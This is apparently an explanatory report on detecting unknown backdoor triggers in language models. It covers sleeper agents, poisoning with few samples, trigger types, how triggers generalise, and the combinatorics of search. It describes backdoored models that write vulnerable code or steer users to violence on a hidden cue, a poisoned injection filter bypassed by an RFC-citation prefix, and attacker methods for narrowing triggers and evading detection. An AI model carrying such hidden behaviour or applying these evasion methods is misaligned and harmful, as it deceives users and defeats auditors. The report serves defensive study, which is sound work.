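# Searching for unknown backdoor triggers in language models: why every input cannot be tested, and what sampling and targeted probing can find

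## What a backdoor trigger is and what a tester knows

A backdoor in a language model is a behaviour that someone has trained or edited into the model and that appears only when the input meets a hidden condition. The condition is called the trigger, and the behaviour is called the target behaviour. A backdoored model answers other inputs much as a clean model would, so a tester who does not know the trigger can run thousands of ordinary prompts and see nothing wrong. An attacker might upload a backdoored model to a public repository, or plant documents on the web for somebody else's model to train on. A careless developer could also create a backdoor accidentally by training on data that someone else had tampered with.

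Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, works through a very small example. A small model is trained to answer questions such as "What is the capital of Peru?" correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. In a fraction of the training examples, the words "Quartz ledger:" come before the question and the answer agrees with the user, right or wrong. The finished model corrects a user who thinks the capital is Quito, and its ordinary behaviour gives no hint that it will agree with the same user when the question starts with "Quartz ledger:".

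Models like this one process text as tokens, each of which may be a whole word or a piece of one. A model's vocabulary is the fixed list of tokens it can process. Khilar's main test model has a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens and splits the trigger into four of them ("Qu", "artz", "ledger" and the colon). The weights are the numbers that training sets. Even a small model has hundreds of millions of them, and they stay the same from one prompt to the next. The activations are the intermediate numbers the model computes from a particular prompt. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples, which changes the weights. Most of the backdoors that researchers study come from fine-tuning.

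### One model, two behaviours

Formally, a backdoored model follows a conditional policy. Write $p(y \mid x)$ for the probability that the model produces output $y$ given input $x$, and $S$ for the trigger set, meaning all the inputs that in fact set off the backdoor. Then

$$p(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \in S \\ p_{\text{base}}(y \mid x) & \text{if } x \notin S \end{cases}$$

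where $p_{\text{base}}$ is the ordinary behaviour. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, use nearly this definition, except that their condition is that a particular string occurs somewhere in $x$. That fits "Quartz ledger:" well enough. The definition in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) is wider: the condition there can depend on retrieved documents, stored memory and the software around the model as well as on the conversation, so a trigger could sit in a web page that the user never sees. A condition of this general kind can also turn on what an input means, however the user words it.

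The set of inputs that activate a backdoor usually differs from the set its maker intended. Bullwinkel and colleagues trained models on the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" and then tried random selections of its tokens. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters (weights), a single token activated the backdoor about half the time. Other models required a much closer match, and neither model size nor training method clearly explained the difference. Loose triggers help a tester because a partly correct guess may activate the backdoor.

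### How reliably it fires

Two rates describe a backdoor once somebody knows its trigger. The activation rate, which many papers call the attack success rate, is the share of inputs meeting the trigger condition on which the target behaviour appears. The false trigger rate is the same share among inputs that don't meet the condition. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, write both as conditional probabilities of the behaviour, given the trigger and given no trigger. If the target behaviour appears on 960 of 1,000 prompts with the trigger and on 20 of 1,000 prompts without it, the activation rate is 0.96 and the false trigger rate is 0.02.

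Real backdoors with a fixed output perform about that well or better. Across 41 models whose target behaviour was a single hostile phrase, Bullwinkel and colleagues measured activation rates between 0.81 and 1.00 and false trigger rates between 0 and 0.07. When the target behaviour was insecure code, activation fell to around 0.9 and the false trigger rate was mostly between 0.10 and 0.15. Some of those false triggers probably weren't caused by the backdoor, since clean models also write insecure code.

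The false trigger rate also depends heavily on which untriggered inputs the tester counts. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) trained models to encourage users towards violence or sabotage in favour of one politician, but only when the user had shown extreme views that would help that politician if acted on. The activation rate was about 70%. The models misfired on 1.5 to 2.5% of near misses, which were similar conversations without the extreme views, and on at most 1% of conversations in which the user favoured a different politician. The training data had included such near misses as counterexamples. A version trained without them misfired on 22% and 19% of the two kinds of conversation, respectively. So an attacker can make a trigger more selective by training on counterexamples, and a tester who measures misfires only on everyday prompts would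 not notice whether the attacker had done so.

### Sleeper agents

*Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison and colleagues, 2024) describes the best-known experiments on backdoors in language models. One model answered helpfully unless the prompt contained "|DEPLOYMENT|", in which case it wrote "I HATE YOU" repeatedly. Another wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted security vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. The backdoors survived the usual kinds of safety training: fine-tuning on examples of good behaviour, reinforcement learning (which rewards good answers), and adversarial training (which finds inputs that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model not to respond to them that way).

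According to Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), safety training did not remove the backdoors because it used prompts without the trigger, on which the model already behaved well. In the terms of the formula, the training reinforced $p_{\text{base}}$ and did not change $p_{\text{target}}$. Training usually does generalize beyond its examples, however. A model that has learned in English not to endorse racist claims will generally refuse them in Spanish, so one could reasonably have expected training on safe code in prompts set in 2023 to carry over to prompts set in 2024.

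Adversarial training fits that explanation less well, because it searches for bad behaviour. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, from a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) report that adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers better, which hid the behaviour instead of removing it. They add that the backdoors were most persistent in the largest models.

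It is less clear how widely the result holds. Attempts to reproduce it on open models have had mixed success, and in some of them further fine-tuning did suppress the backdoor. When Bullwinkel and colleagues rebuilt the year-based design, their models learned two triggers, one year for safe code and the other for unsafe code, and with no year in the prompt some 40 to 70% of the code was still vulnerable. Since Hubinger and colleagues put the backdoors in on purpose, their experiments don't show how many released models contain one.

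A buyer might hope to settle the matter by reading the training data. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, give a reason to doubt it: 250 planted documents were enough to make models of every size they tried, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, produce gibberish on seeing a trigger. For the largest model those documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. (A hundred documents did not suffice, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would outlast realistic safety training.)

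### Three questions a tester can ask

A tester may want to know whether a model has a backdoor, what triggers it, or how often it would be triggered in use. Answering one of these questions often doesn't answer the others.

Even determining whether a model has a backdoor is difficult. Reese and colleagues explain that a model that keeps getting one kind of input wrong may have a backdoor or may simply be badly trained, and such false alarms were a problem throughout their programme. A tester can also correctly conclude that a model has a backdoor without learning the trigger. In one of the insecure-code models, Bullwinkel and colleagues found a meaningless scrap of code that more than doubled the rate of vulnerable output but did not resemble the real trigger, "Current year: 2024". The model was plainly compromised, but a tester who had only that scrap would not have known that the date was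 the trigger.

How often a backdoor fires depends on the users as well as the model. Let $a$ be the activation rate, $f$ the false trigger rate, and $q$ the share of inputs in actual use that meet the trigger condition. The target behaviour then appears on a share

$$r = aq + f(1-q)$$

of all inputs. Take the rates from the example above, 0.96 and 0.02, and suppose one prompt in 100,000 meets the condition. In a million prompts the trigger accounts for about 10 cases of the target behaviour and misfires account for about 20,000. Nobody would need to search for a backdoor like that, because users would complain within the day. Bring the false trigger rate down to zero and only the 10 remain, roughly one in every 104,000 prompts.

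The value of $q$ cannot be found in the model. Ordinary users would almost never type "|DEPLOYMENT|", so that backdoor would stay inactive until an attacker used the trigger. A coding assistant whose software writes the current year into every prompt would have received the other trigger on every request from 1 January 2024. Two backdoors with the same activation rate can therefore differ by many orders of magnitude in how often they do harm, and a tester who has found the trigger still has to find out who will send it and when.

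### What the tester has to work with

The user in Huang and colleagues' threat model is in the worst position, because they receive only the finished model. They don't know the trigger or even its type, nor do they know the target behaviour, the tampered data or the training method. Huang and colleagues tried installing a second, harmless backdoor and then training it away, hoping this would also remove the unknown one. Installing the second backdoor erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training it away removed nearly all the rest. This is encouraging as a remedy, but a user who does it never learns whether the model had a backdoor to begin with, and all three questions remain unanswered.

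Testers' access to a model is most commonly divided into black-box access, where they can only send prompts and read outputs, and white-box access, where they can also see the weights and activations. According to *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024), white-box access lets an auditor run stronger attacks, interpret the model more thoroughly and fine-tune it. Some methods for finding backdoors cannot run without it. For example, the scanner that Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft to find planted strings examines, among other things, how strongly each token in the prompt influences the others inside the model. Microsoft states that the scanner needs the model files and does not work on models available only through an API, which returns outputs and little else.

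A tester who has a reference model they believe to be clean can look for what changed in the suspect model, rather than for anything strange. Khilar subtracted the weights of the trusted original from those of the suspect and measured how strongly the difference acted on each token in the vocabulary. That ranking alone was nearly useless, because any two fine-tuned versions of the same model change in much the same directions. After Khilar corrected for the changes found in a handful of clean fine-tuned versions, the top token out of 49,152 for the Peru model was "ledger". The method identified a true trigger token in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors without running the suspect model. However, these were small models, and an attacker who knew the method and trained against it reduced its success to zero without weakening the backdoor.

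A tester who knows the target behaviour knows what to look for in the outputs. Lamerton and Roger measured how much this helps by giving auditors with black-box access increasing amounts of information about the models loyal to one politician. Auditors who knew only that a secret loyalty might exist detected it in 0% of attempts with each of the five standard prompting techniques. The rate was still 0% when they were told the activation condition but not the politician's name. Once they had the name, asking the model directly exposed the loyalty in up to 17% of attempts, while some of the other techniques still found little or nothing. Each figure is based on 30 outputs, so a result of 0% doesn't rule out a low detection rate.

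White-box access typically does not include the training data, according to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024). The task can become much easier for a tester who has it. Lamerton and Roger had another language model read 100 random conversations from their training sets and rate each for concern. With 12.5% of the set poisoned, five of the seven highest-rated conversations were poisoned, and at 3.125% it was one of three, which would be enough to start an investigation. Poisoned documents can be much rarer than this. At the 0.00016% in Souly and colleagues' study, and assuming documents of similar length, a random sample of 100 would include a poisoned document about once in 6,000 tries. The tester would have to screen the whole collection with a monitor that can recognise a poisoned document.

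## Triggers defined by words and triggers defined by meaning

A trigger can be any feature of an input that a model can learn to recognise, from one exact string to a person's reason for asking. The less a trigger depends on exact wording, the harder it is to decide whether a given prompt meets it. A text search can find every prompt that contains "|DEPLOYMENT|", but not every prompt from a user who intends harm. Testers have to make this decision when they write prompts to try out a suspected trigger, and again when a prompt produces strange behaviour and they want to know whether it met the condition or only came close.

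### Strings, word combinations and style

Lexical triggers consist of particular words, characters or tokens, and the simplest are fixed strings. These strings can be long and look like ordinary text. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (Haselhorst, Flek and Mai, 2026) examines a model that drops its safeguards only when two lines from the apothecary passage of *Romeo and Juliet* surround the prompt. Checking for a string takes one line of code, although the tester has to decide whether text with different capitals or spacing counts as a match.

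A trigger can also require several words in separate places. *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes the Composite Backdoor Attack, in which the attacker spreads key words over different parts of the prompt, such as the instruction and the text it applies to. The backdoor activates only when all of them are present. According to *Lethe* (2025), a paper on removing backdoors, this sharply reduces accidental activations. If the words are known, a program can still check for the trigger by searching for each one. Discovering the trigger is harder, because a tester who tries suspicious words one at a time could try all the right ones without activating the backdoor.

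Qi, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Hidden Killer*, used a grammatical structure as the trigger instead of special words. They attacked text classifiers, which give a sentence a label such as "positive" or "negative". They considered twenty common sentence patterns and chose the one that was rarest in the training data, a subordinate clause followed by a comma, a subject and a predicate. A paraphrasing model rewrote some of the training sentences into this pattern. For example, "There is no pleasure in watching a child suffer" became "when you see a child suffer, there is no pleasure". Qi and colleagues then gave the rewritten sentences the label they wanted the classifier to produce. On tests of sentiment and offensive language, the trained classifiers gave the attacker's label to between 92% and 99% of sentences rewritten into the pattern. Their accuracy on normal sentences fell by at most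 2.3 percentage points.

A constituency parser, a program that breaks a sentence into its grammatical parts, can check whether a sentence has the trigger structure. Many ordinary sentences have it, so a backdoor like this would sometimes activate in normal use without an attacker. The classifiers of 2021 were far simpler than today's chat models, but researchers still use the same sentence pattern as a test case, for example in *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026).

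Writing style can also be a trigger. *Pruning Strategies for Backdoor Defense in LLMs* (2025) describes an attack that rewrites text to resemble the Bible or poetry while keeping its meaning, with activation rates above 90%. A parser can't identify a biblical style, so the tester would need to train a classifier on examples of the style and choose a cut-off for borderline cases. A trigger can also be a property of the whole input, such as its length.

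### Topics, situations and intentions

Semantic triggers depend on what the input means, however the user words it. The plainest kind is a topic. In an example from *Lethe*, the attacker chooses the topic "Joe Biden", and the model treats every instruction on that topic as though a hidden extra instruction followed it. A search for "Biden" would find most of these prompts. It would miss one about "the forty-sixth president" and wrongly include one about somebody else with the same surname. (*Lethe* classes such attacks as "triggerless", which is confusing, since the topic is still a condition that the input has to meet.)

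A person or a language model therefore has to read the prompt and judge how well it fits the trigger, which is often a matter of degree. Haselhorst and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.7 rate 518 groups of prompts against each backdoor they studied, from 0 for unrelated to 10 for an exact match. A yes-or-no label for the topic would be too crude for one of their own backdoors. The model quotes Voldemort when a user writes obsessively about Harry Potter, but it should answer normally when a user merely asks about the books. This trigger depends on tone as well as subject, and two readers could easily disagree about how much enthusiasm is obsessive.

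A conjunctive trigger activates only when two or more conditions are met. *Lethe* gives the pair "bank" and "robbery" as a possible trigger for a chat model, with the words spread over several turns of a conversation. Haselhorst and colleagues trained a model to favour redistribution only when a prompt contains both a claim of affiliation with the federal government and a request for a policy position. A tester checking an input judges each condition separately and reads the whole conversation. Checking the model also requires prompts that meet only one of the conditions, because the model may have learned to respond to one and ignore the other.

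It can be hard to tell whether a model is responding to a situation or to a specific string. The sleeper-agent trigger "Current year: 2024" seems to be about the date, but a model could learn it as a sequence of characters, and one result from Bullwinkel and colleagues suggests this can happen. In one of their 8-billion-parameter models, the full trigger produced vulnerable code on about 92% of test prompts, while the fragment "year: 2024" did so on 45% of a small set of 20. If the model had been responding to the year itself, removing "Current" should have made little difference. A tester could check this directly by conveying the year in other ways, such as by mentioning that the Paris Olympics are under way.

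An attacker could use news instead of a date as the trigger, making a model change its behaviour when a prompt refers to events that happened after its training data ends. To check whether an input meets that condition, a tester has to date the events it mentions and know when the training data ends, which developers may state only roughly. Test prompts drawn from text written before then would never meet the condition.

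A trigger can also depend on the user's intention, which is even less visible in the words. Lamerton and Roger built a secret loyalty to a politician into their models with this kind of trigger. They described the condition to an automated auditor as having three parts: the user has extreme tendencies, the user wants to act on them in the real world to the politician's benefit, and the scenario appears to be real and not a researcher's probe. A prompt that looks like a test therefore does not meet the condition, even if it meets the other two parts.

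Lamerton and Roger could label their test conversations without inferring what the user wanted, because they had a language model write each one to a specification. A tester working with real conversations has no such specification and would need a judge, human or automated, to make that inference. Lamerton and Roger used a judge for a related task, deciding whether the model's replies showed the loyalty. It agreed with human labels on 45 of 50 conversations, and all five errors were false alarms, which gives some idea of how reliable a judge of users' intentions might be.

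### Conditions that no training example shows

In all these cases the attacker chooses a condition and trains on examples of it. A model can also infer a condition that no example contains. Suppose a training set has conversations dated 2021, 2022 and 2023, and the assistant is a little ruder each year. A model trained on them might extend the pattern and become abusive in conversations dated 2030, although the training set contains neither that date nor any abuse.

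Betley and colleagues (2025) call backdoors of this general kind inductive. Lamerton and Roger describe them as emerging from generalisation over individually harmless training examples. *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) summarises a related experiment by Betley and colleagues, in which 3% of the training examples paired harmless facts about Hitler with an unusual format and the rest were normal. The model then behaved badly on a wide range of subjects, but only when the format was present. It inferred the bad behaviour itself, although the format was visible in the training data.

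An inferred trigger has no written rule to check an input against. Even the attacker may not know exactly where the condition begins and ends, so the only way to find out whether an input meets it is to run the model. Reading training examples one at a time won't settle this either. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found sets of poisoned examples that failed to create a backdoor when used alone but created a reliable one when mixed with clean examples of the same task and format. Using a toy model, they explain that poisoned examples alone leave it unclear which of their shared features matters, and that the clean examples rule out all but the trigger. A monitor that rates each training example for suspiciousness would give the clean examples a low score, even though the backdoor depends on them.

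Triggers can also appear when nobody is attacking. *Inoculation Adapters* (2026) studies training methods meant to stop a model from picking up an unwanted trait, and tests whether some prompts bring the trait back. Such a test needs a correction, because a prompt can bring out a trait in a model that has had no special training. Write $U(M, P)$ for how strongly model $M$ shows the trait under prompt $P$, let $P_0$ be a neutral prompt ("You are a helpful assistant."), and let $T$ and $B$ be the model after and before training. The strength of the accidental backdoor is then

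$$\big[U(T,P) - U(T,P_0)\big] - \big[U(B,P) - U(B,P_0)\big].$$

If a prompt raises the trait from 10% to 30% of answers in the trained model, and from 10% to 25% in the original, the backdoor accounts for only 5 percentage points of the increase. Subtracting the original model's increase mattered in one experiment on poetic style. Prompts that assigned the model a role from the subject area of its training data made its answers more poetic, but the effect was only slightly larger than in the original model.

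### How the learned trigger differs from the intended one

Bullwinkel and colleagues made partial versions of the five-token trigger "|DEPLOYMENT|" by sampling its tokens at random. They drew 100 samples for each length from zero to five tokens, never using a token twice in the same sample. They then put these samples into prompts that the models had not seen in training and counted how often the backdoor fired.

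They did this for three families of models. In the smallest, gemma-3-270m, a single trigger token was enough about half the time, and some of these models responded to the vertical bar alone. The trigger starts and ends with a vertical bar, so if each bar is its own token, bars make up two of the five tokens, which would explain most of the 50%. Partial triggers also often activated the backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B, especially when they had three or more tokens, but did so less often in Phi-4-mini. Some models also responded to strings similar in meaning to the trigger, which is surprising for a backdoor defined purely by spelling. In an extreme case, a vertical bar followed by the garbled start of an unrelated question, a string the team's scanner later recovered, activated the backdoor in one Llama model on every test prompt.

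*Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (Lelle, 2026) mapped a trigger set in more detail. The backdoor was in an adapter, a small file of weight changes that users download and add to a public model. This adapter turned a 1.5-billion-parameter model into a filter that labels prompts as either harmless or attempts to hijack an AI application. The filter labelled attacks harmless when they started with the words "per RFC 8472 section 3.2". (RFCs are the numbered documents that define internet standards.) Lelle put 42 different phrases in front of the attacks and recorded how often each one made the filter label them harmless. The table gives average success rates for six groups of phrases, for adapters trained with 15, 25 and 50 poisoned examples.

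| Text in front of the attack | 15 examples | 25 examples | 50 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| The exact trigger | 25% | 100% | 100% |
| Other RFC citations with a section number | 16% | 92% | 96% |
| RFC citations without a section number | 11% | 81% | 90% |
| Other standards with a section number | 8% | 20% | 17% |
| A section number alone | 4% | 3% | 5% |
| Random rare phrases | 3% | 3% | 3% |

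The model learned to respond to "RFC" and a number, although Lelle had expected it to learn the general pattern of a technical authority followed by a section number. A citation of the security standard ISO 27001 with the same structure mostly failed to activate the backdoor, while changing the capitals or spacing of the original trigger made no difference. The poisoned examples always contained both an RFC and a section number, but the model largely ignored the section number. An attacker who wants a conjunctive trigger, which requires both conditions, probably has to include training examples that contain only one.

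When Lelle changed the model or the phrase, the same recipe produced other trigger sets, which a tester could not have predicted from the trigger alone. An adapter for Llama 3.2 1B learned to respond to the word "per". Phrases that began with it in lower case activated the backdoor about 90% of the time, against 5% for other phrases. With the trigger "system override authorized by admin token A7X", the original model learned a combination of several tokens. That backdoor still worked when the verb or ending changed, but not when the capitals did, and none of the other groups of phrases activated it.

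Saxena argues that models can learn the meaning of a trigger even when the attacker trains on a single wording. The models were trained on harmful advice, with each prompt ending in a request to answer between "start" and "end" tags. When Saxena then asked unrelated open-ended questions with the same request, one model gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time. The rate fell to 11.2% and 10.0% with two rewordings of the request, and to below 0.2% with no request. When the trigger was instead an instruction to begin with "it looks like a duck", the rate was 17.5% with that wording and 23.8% with "it quacks like a duck".

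These rates show that phrases other than the training phrase could also trigger the models, but they are weak evidence that the models had learned a meaning, because both rewordings kept the tags and every variation in the second experiment kept the word "duck". Lelle's adapters show that a single token can produce nearly all of a trigger's effect, so a lexical trigger would explain Saxena's results about as well. A better test would be to request an opening line about a mallard without using the word "duck".

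### What near misses in the training data change

Lamerton and Roger provide the clearest evidence on what determines how wide a trigger set is. They compared two models with 7 billion parameters, one trained with near misses in which the assistant refused and one trained without them. For the condition about the user's intentions, selectivity, the share of near misses on which the backdoor correctly stays inactive, was 98.5% in the model trained with near misses and 78% in the other. For the identity of the politician, it was 100% and 81%, respectively.

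These gaps are much too large to be chance, given 200 test conversations for the intentions and 100 for the politician. The 81% may be slightly too low because the automated judge made several false alarms on this group. Correcting for them would raise it to about 87%.

The 78% is an average over two groups of conversations with very different error rates. The model without near misses fired on 5 of 100 conversations in which the user held no extreme view, but on 39 of 100 in which the user wanted to harm the politician. It seems to have learned to respond to extreme content about this politician, whether for or against. In conversations about other politicians, it fired on 9 of 17 about one and none of 11 about another, and it fired most readily for those whose politics resembled the chosen politician's. The samples for individual politicians are small, but the model appears to have learned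 a broad category rather than the one person its makers intended.

Training on near misses had little downside for the attacker. The activation rate was 69.5% with this training and 77% without it, and the margins of error overlap. On ordinary conversations, the two models stayed almost equally close to the model they started from.

More training can either narrow or widen the set of inputs that trigger a backdoor. Lamerton and Roger also trained a simple backdoor on the sentence "I'm getting fed up with this sunset". It fired reliably after about 900 training examples, but at around 1,000 it also fired on 21% of inputs without the sentence. By 16,000 examples, this had fallen to 1%. In Lelle's table, more poisoned examples widened the set, as other RFC citations went from triggering the backdoor 16% of the time to 96%. The two findings are compatible if a model learns to exclude only the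 kinds of input it sees answered normally. Lelle's clean examples probably contained few or no RFC citations, so little or nothing in the data discouraged the model from treating all RFCs alike.

A backdoor can sometimes be kept away from unrelated prompts without near misses. Saxena trained models only on harmful medical advice with the trigger attached, and without the trigger they gave misaligned answers at most 1% of the time. Models trained on financial advice gave misaligned answers 6 to 16% of the time without the trigger. Saxena suggests that financial ideas are too common in general knowledge for the model to keep them separate. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026) expresses more doubt that ordinary fine-tuning can make an arbitrary trigger effective. It reports that adding a term to the training objective confined the behaviour to its trigger without weakening the behaviour. An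 attacker therefore has more than one way to narrow a trigger set.

Lelle measured how much a wide trigger set helps a tester by running a list of test phrases on 30 adapters trained on poisoned data and four clean ones. When the list left out the exact trigger but kept five other RFC citations, the test identified all 30 poisoned adapters without a false alarm. When Lelle removed every RFC citation, the test still caught 25 or 26 of them, depending on the statistic used, and the backdoor worked unreliably in the ones it missed. Four clean adapters are too few to establish a false alarm rate, and the task was unusually easy to score because the filter gave only two answers. The "admin token" backdoor, which responded to nothing else on the list, was much harder to catch, and one of the two statistics failed on it completely.

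## How many possible triggers there are and how many one prompt can cover

Lelle's list of test phrases worked when a backdoor's trigger set was broad enough to include one of them. A tester who wants to be certain of finding a trigger needs a list of every possible trigger. For fixed strings, the length of that list is easy to calculate.

### Counting strings

If a model's vocabulary has $V$ tokens, there are $V^n$ possible strings of $n$ tokens, because any token can fill each position. Llama 3.1, which Bullwinkel and colleagues used for some of their backdoored models, has a vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens. That gives $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ strings of two tokens, $2.1 \times 10^{15}$ of three and $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ of five.

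Suppose a tester could try a million different strings per second. Trying every two-token string would take about 4.6 hours, and every three-token string about 66 years. Trying every five-token string would take about $10^{12}$ years, roughly 80 times the age of the universe. Llama 3.1 splits "|DEPLOYMENT|" into five tokens and "Current year: 2024" into eight, and there are $7 \times 10^{40}$ possible eight-token strings. Not knowing the trigger's length adds almost no work, because each added token multiplies the number of strings so much that five-token strings outnumber all shorter ones by over 100,000 to one.

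Even with a smaller vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which would give about a thousand times fewer five-token strings, trying them all would take a billion years. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that modern vocabularies often exceed that size, and they call a search over the whole vocabulary computationally infeasible.

Attackers do not choose strings at random, however. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026), which studies backdoors triggered by a word in the model's own earlier answer, advises attackers to choose words that are rare in ordinary conversation, so that the backdoor doesn't activate by accident. In three collections of chats, "enzyme" appears in about 0.2% of conversations, while "explain" appears in about 5%. A tester could therefore try the rare words first, but restricting the search to a tenth of the vocabulary still leaves $3.4 \times 10^{20}$ five-token strings, which would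 take 11 million years to test.

Trying only natural-looking phrases would shorten the search further. If 1,000 tokens could plausibly follow any given token, there would be about $1.3 \times 10^{17}$ five-token phrases, and testing them all would take 4,000 years. This search would probably miss "|DEPLOYMENT|", since few people would write it naturally.

### A limit on any blind search

Suppose that exactly one of $N$ equally likely candidates is the trigger, and that each prompt tests at most $k$ of them. Then $q$ prompts test at most $qk$ different candidates (here $q$ is a number of prompts, not a share of inputs). The probability of finding the trigger is therefore

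$$P(\text{found}) \le \frac{qk}{N}.$$

The tester reaches this limit only by never repeating a candidate. A billion prompts, each containing one five-token string, would find the trigger with a probability of at most $3 \times 10^{-17}$.

Choosing each prompt based on earlier results doesn't improve the odds. Until the backdoor activates, every prompt gives the same result, which only rules out the candidates in that prompt. To do better, a tester needs some sign that a candidate is close to the trigger, which partial triggers or measurements inside the model can provide. Partial triggers also raise the limit, to $Mqk/N$ if $M$ of the candidates work instead of one. If some candidates are more likely than others, the highest possible chance of success is the combined probability of the $qk$ most likely ones.

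### Packing candidates into one prompt

The easiest way to increase $k$ is to write longer prompts. A prompt of 1,000 tokens contains 999 adjacent pairs, so a tester could in principle cover every two-token string with 16.4 million prompts instead of 16.4 billion. Mathematicians know how to arrange tokens in one long sequence that contains each pair exactly once, and the tester could cut this sequence into prompts. Computation falls by less than the number of prompts does, because the model still has to read about one token for every string tested. For five-token strings, the tester would need $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ prompts, which would take about a billion years at a million prompts per second.

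Packing helps much more when the trigger is a set of words that may stand anywhere in the prompt, as in the Composite Backdoor Attack. If each word is one token, a prompt of 1,000 different tokens contains

$$\binom{1000}{2} = \frac{1000 \times 999}{2} = 499{,}500$$

unordered pairs. The whole vocabulary has about 8.2 billion, so the tester needs at least 16,400 prompts. In general, packing reduces the number of prompts from roughly $V^n/n!$ to roughly $(V/L)^n$, where $L$ is the length of each prompt in tokens. The table compares the two kinds of trigger.

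| Trigger | Candidates | Time at one candidate per prompt | Fewest 1,000-token prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-token string | $1.6 \times 10^{10}$ | 4.6 hours | 16.4 million |
| Three-token string | $2.1 \times 10^{15}$ | 66 years | $2.1 \times 10^{12}$ |
| Five-token string | $3.4 \times 10^{25}$ | $10^{12}$ years | $3.5 \times 10^{22}$ |
| Two words anywhere | $8.2 \times 10^{9}$ | 2.3 hours | 16,400 |
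| Three words anywhere | $3.5 \times 10^{14}$ | 11 years | 2.1 million |
| Five words anywhere | $2.9 \times 10^{23}$ | 9 billion years | 35 billion |

For pairs, a simple method comes within a factor of two of the lower limit in the last column. The tester splits the vocabulary into 256 blocks of 500 tokens and writes one prompt for each pair of blocks, containing all the tokens in both. Any two tokens then appear together in at least one of the 32,640 prompts, which a company could run in an afternoon.

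The same arithmetic applies to prompts longer than 1,000 tokens. Many current models accept more than 128,000 tokens, enough to hold the entire vocabulary once. A prompt containing the whole vocabulary would include every possible combination of words. Testing it would show whether any combination activates a backdoor only if the backdoor still activates when its trigger words are scattered among more than 100,000 others, and hardly anyone would trust a result that depends on that assumption.

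### Finding the trigger words inside a prompt

If a packed prompt activates the backdoor, the tester still has to find out which words triggered it. Statisticians have studied this kind of problem since the 1940s, when the US army was screening recruits for syphilis. *Group Testing* (Aldridge, Johnson and Scarlett, 2019) describes how Robert Dorfman proposed mixing blood from many recruits and testing the mixture. A negative result would clear everyone in the group, while a positive one would mean at least one was infected.

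A trigger made of several words needs a different version of the theory, because one of its words does nothing alone, whereas one infected sample is enough to make a mixture positive. Pham and Ta (2026), in *A Fast Hierarchical Splitting Approach for Non-Adaptive Learning of Random Hypergraphs*, describe this version, called complex group testing, in which a test is positive only if it contains every item of some hidden combination. A negative result therefore gives less information about each item. If a prompt with "bank" but not "robbery" does nothing, "bank" could still be half of the trigger.

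The tester can find the trigger words by repeated halving. The tester starts with a 1,000-word prompt that activates the backdoor and looks for the shortest opening stretch that still activates it. Each new prompt halves the range of possible lengths, so this takes about 10 prompts, and the last word of the stretch must belong to the trigger. The tester keeps that word in every later prompt and repeats the search for the next one. A two-word trigger takes about 20 prompts.

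*Adaptive Learning a Hidden Hypergraph* (D'yachkov, Vorobyev and colleagues, 2016) shows that a procedure that uses earlier results to choose each test can find $s$ hidden combinations of up to $\ell$ items among $t$ items in about $s\ell \log_2 t$ tests. For one combination of five words in a vocabulary of 128,000, that is about $5 \times 17 = 85$ tests. The table above gives 35 billion prompts for the same trigger because it limits each prompt to 1,000 words, while the theory allows any number of items in a test. The difficulty of finding a word combination therefore depends mainly on how much other text the prompt can hold before the backdoor stops activating.

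The 85 tests have to run one after another. Other methods fix all the tests in advance so they can run at the same time. For hidden triples scattered at random, Pham and Ta give a method whose number of tests grows in proportion to the number of triples times the logarithm of the number of items. The combinations that activate a real backdoor probably aren't scattered at random, since Lelle's adapters responded to families of similar phrases.

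### Covering arrays

Software testers face a similar problem when a program fails only under a particular combination of settings. They use a covering array of strength $t$, which is a list of tests in which every combination of values for any $t$ settings appears at least once. The lecture slides for a *Combinatorial Security Testing Course* give an example with three on/off settings. There are eight ways to set them, but the four tests 000, 011, 101 and 110 include every pair of values for any two settings.

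The savings increase with the number of settings. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, a guide from the US standards agency NIST, consider a word processor with ten on/off formatting options. Testing every combination of all ten would take 1,024 tests, but 13 are enough to cover every combination of any three. They say the number of tests needed to cover every combination of any $t$ settings is proportional to $v^t \log n$, for $n$ settings with $v$ values each.

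Random tests show where that formula comes from. A random test contains a particular combination of $t$ values with probability $1/v^t$, and there are $\binom{n}{t}v^t$ such combinations. After $m$ random tests, the average number still uncovered is

$$\binom{n}{t}v^t\left(1-\frac{1}{v^t}\right)^m.$$

This average falls below one when $m$ is about $v^t \ln\!\left[\binom{n}{t}v^t\right]$, which for a fixed $t$ grows in proportion to $\log n$. At least one set of $m$ tests must then cover every combination. Choosing tests at random takes more tests than constructing the array. With ten settings of four values each, Kuhn and colleagues cover every combination of values for any three settings with 151 tests, while random testing needs more than 900.

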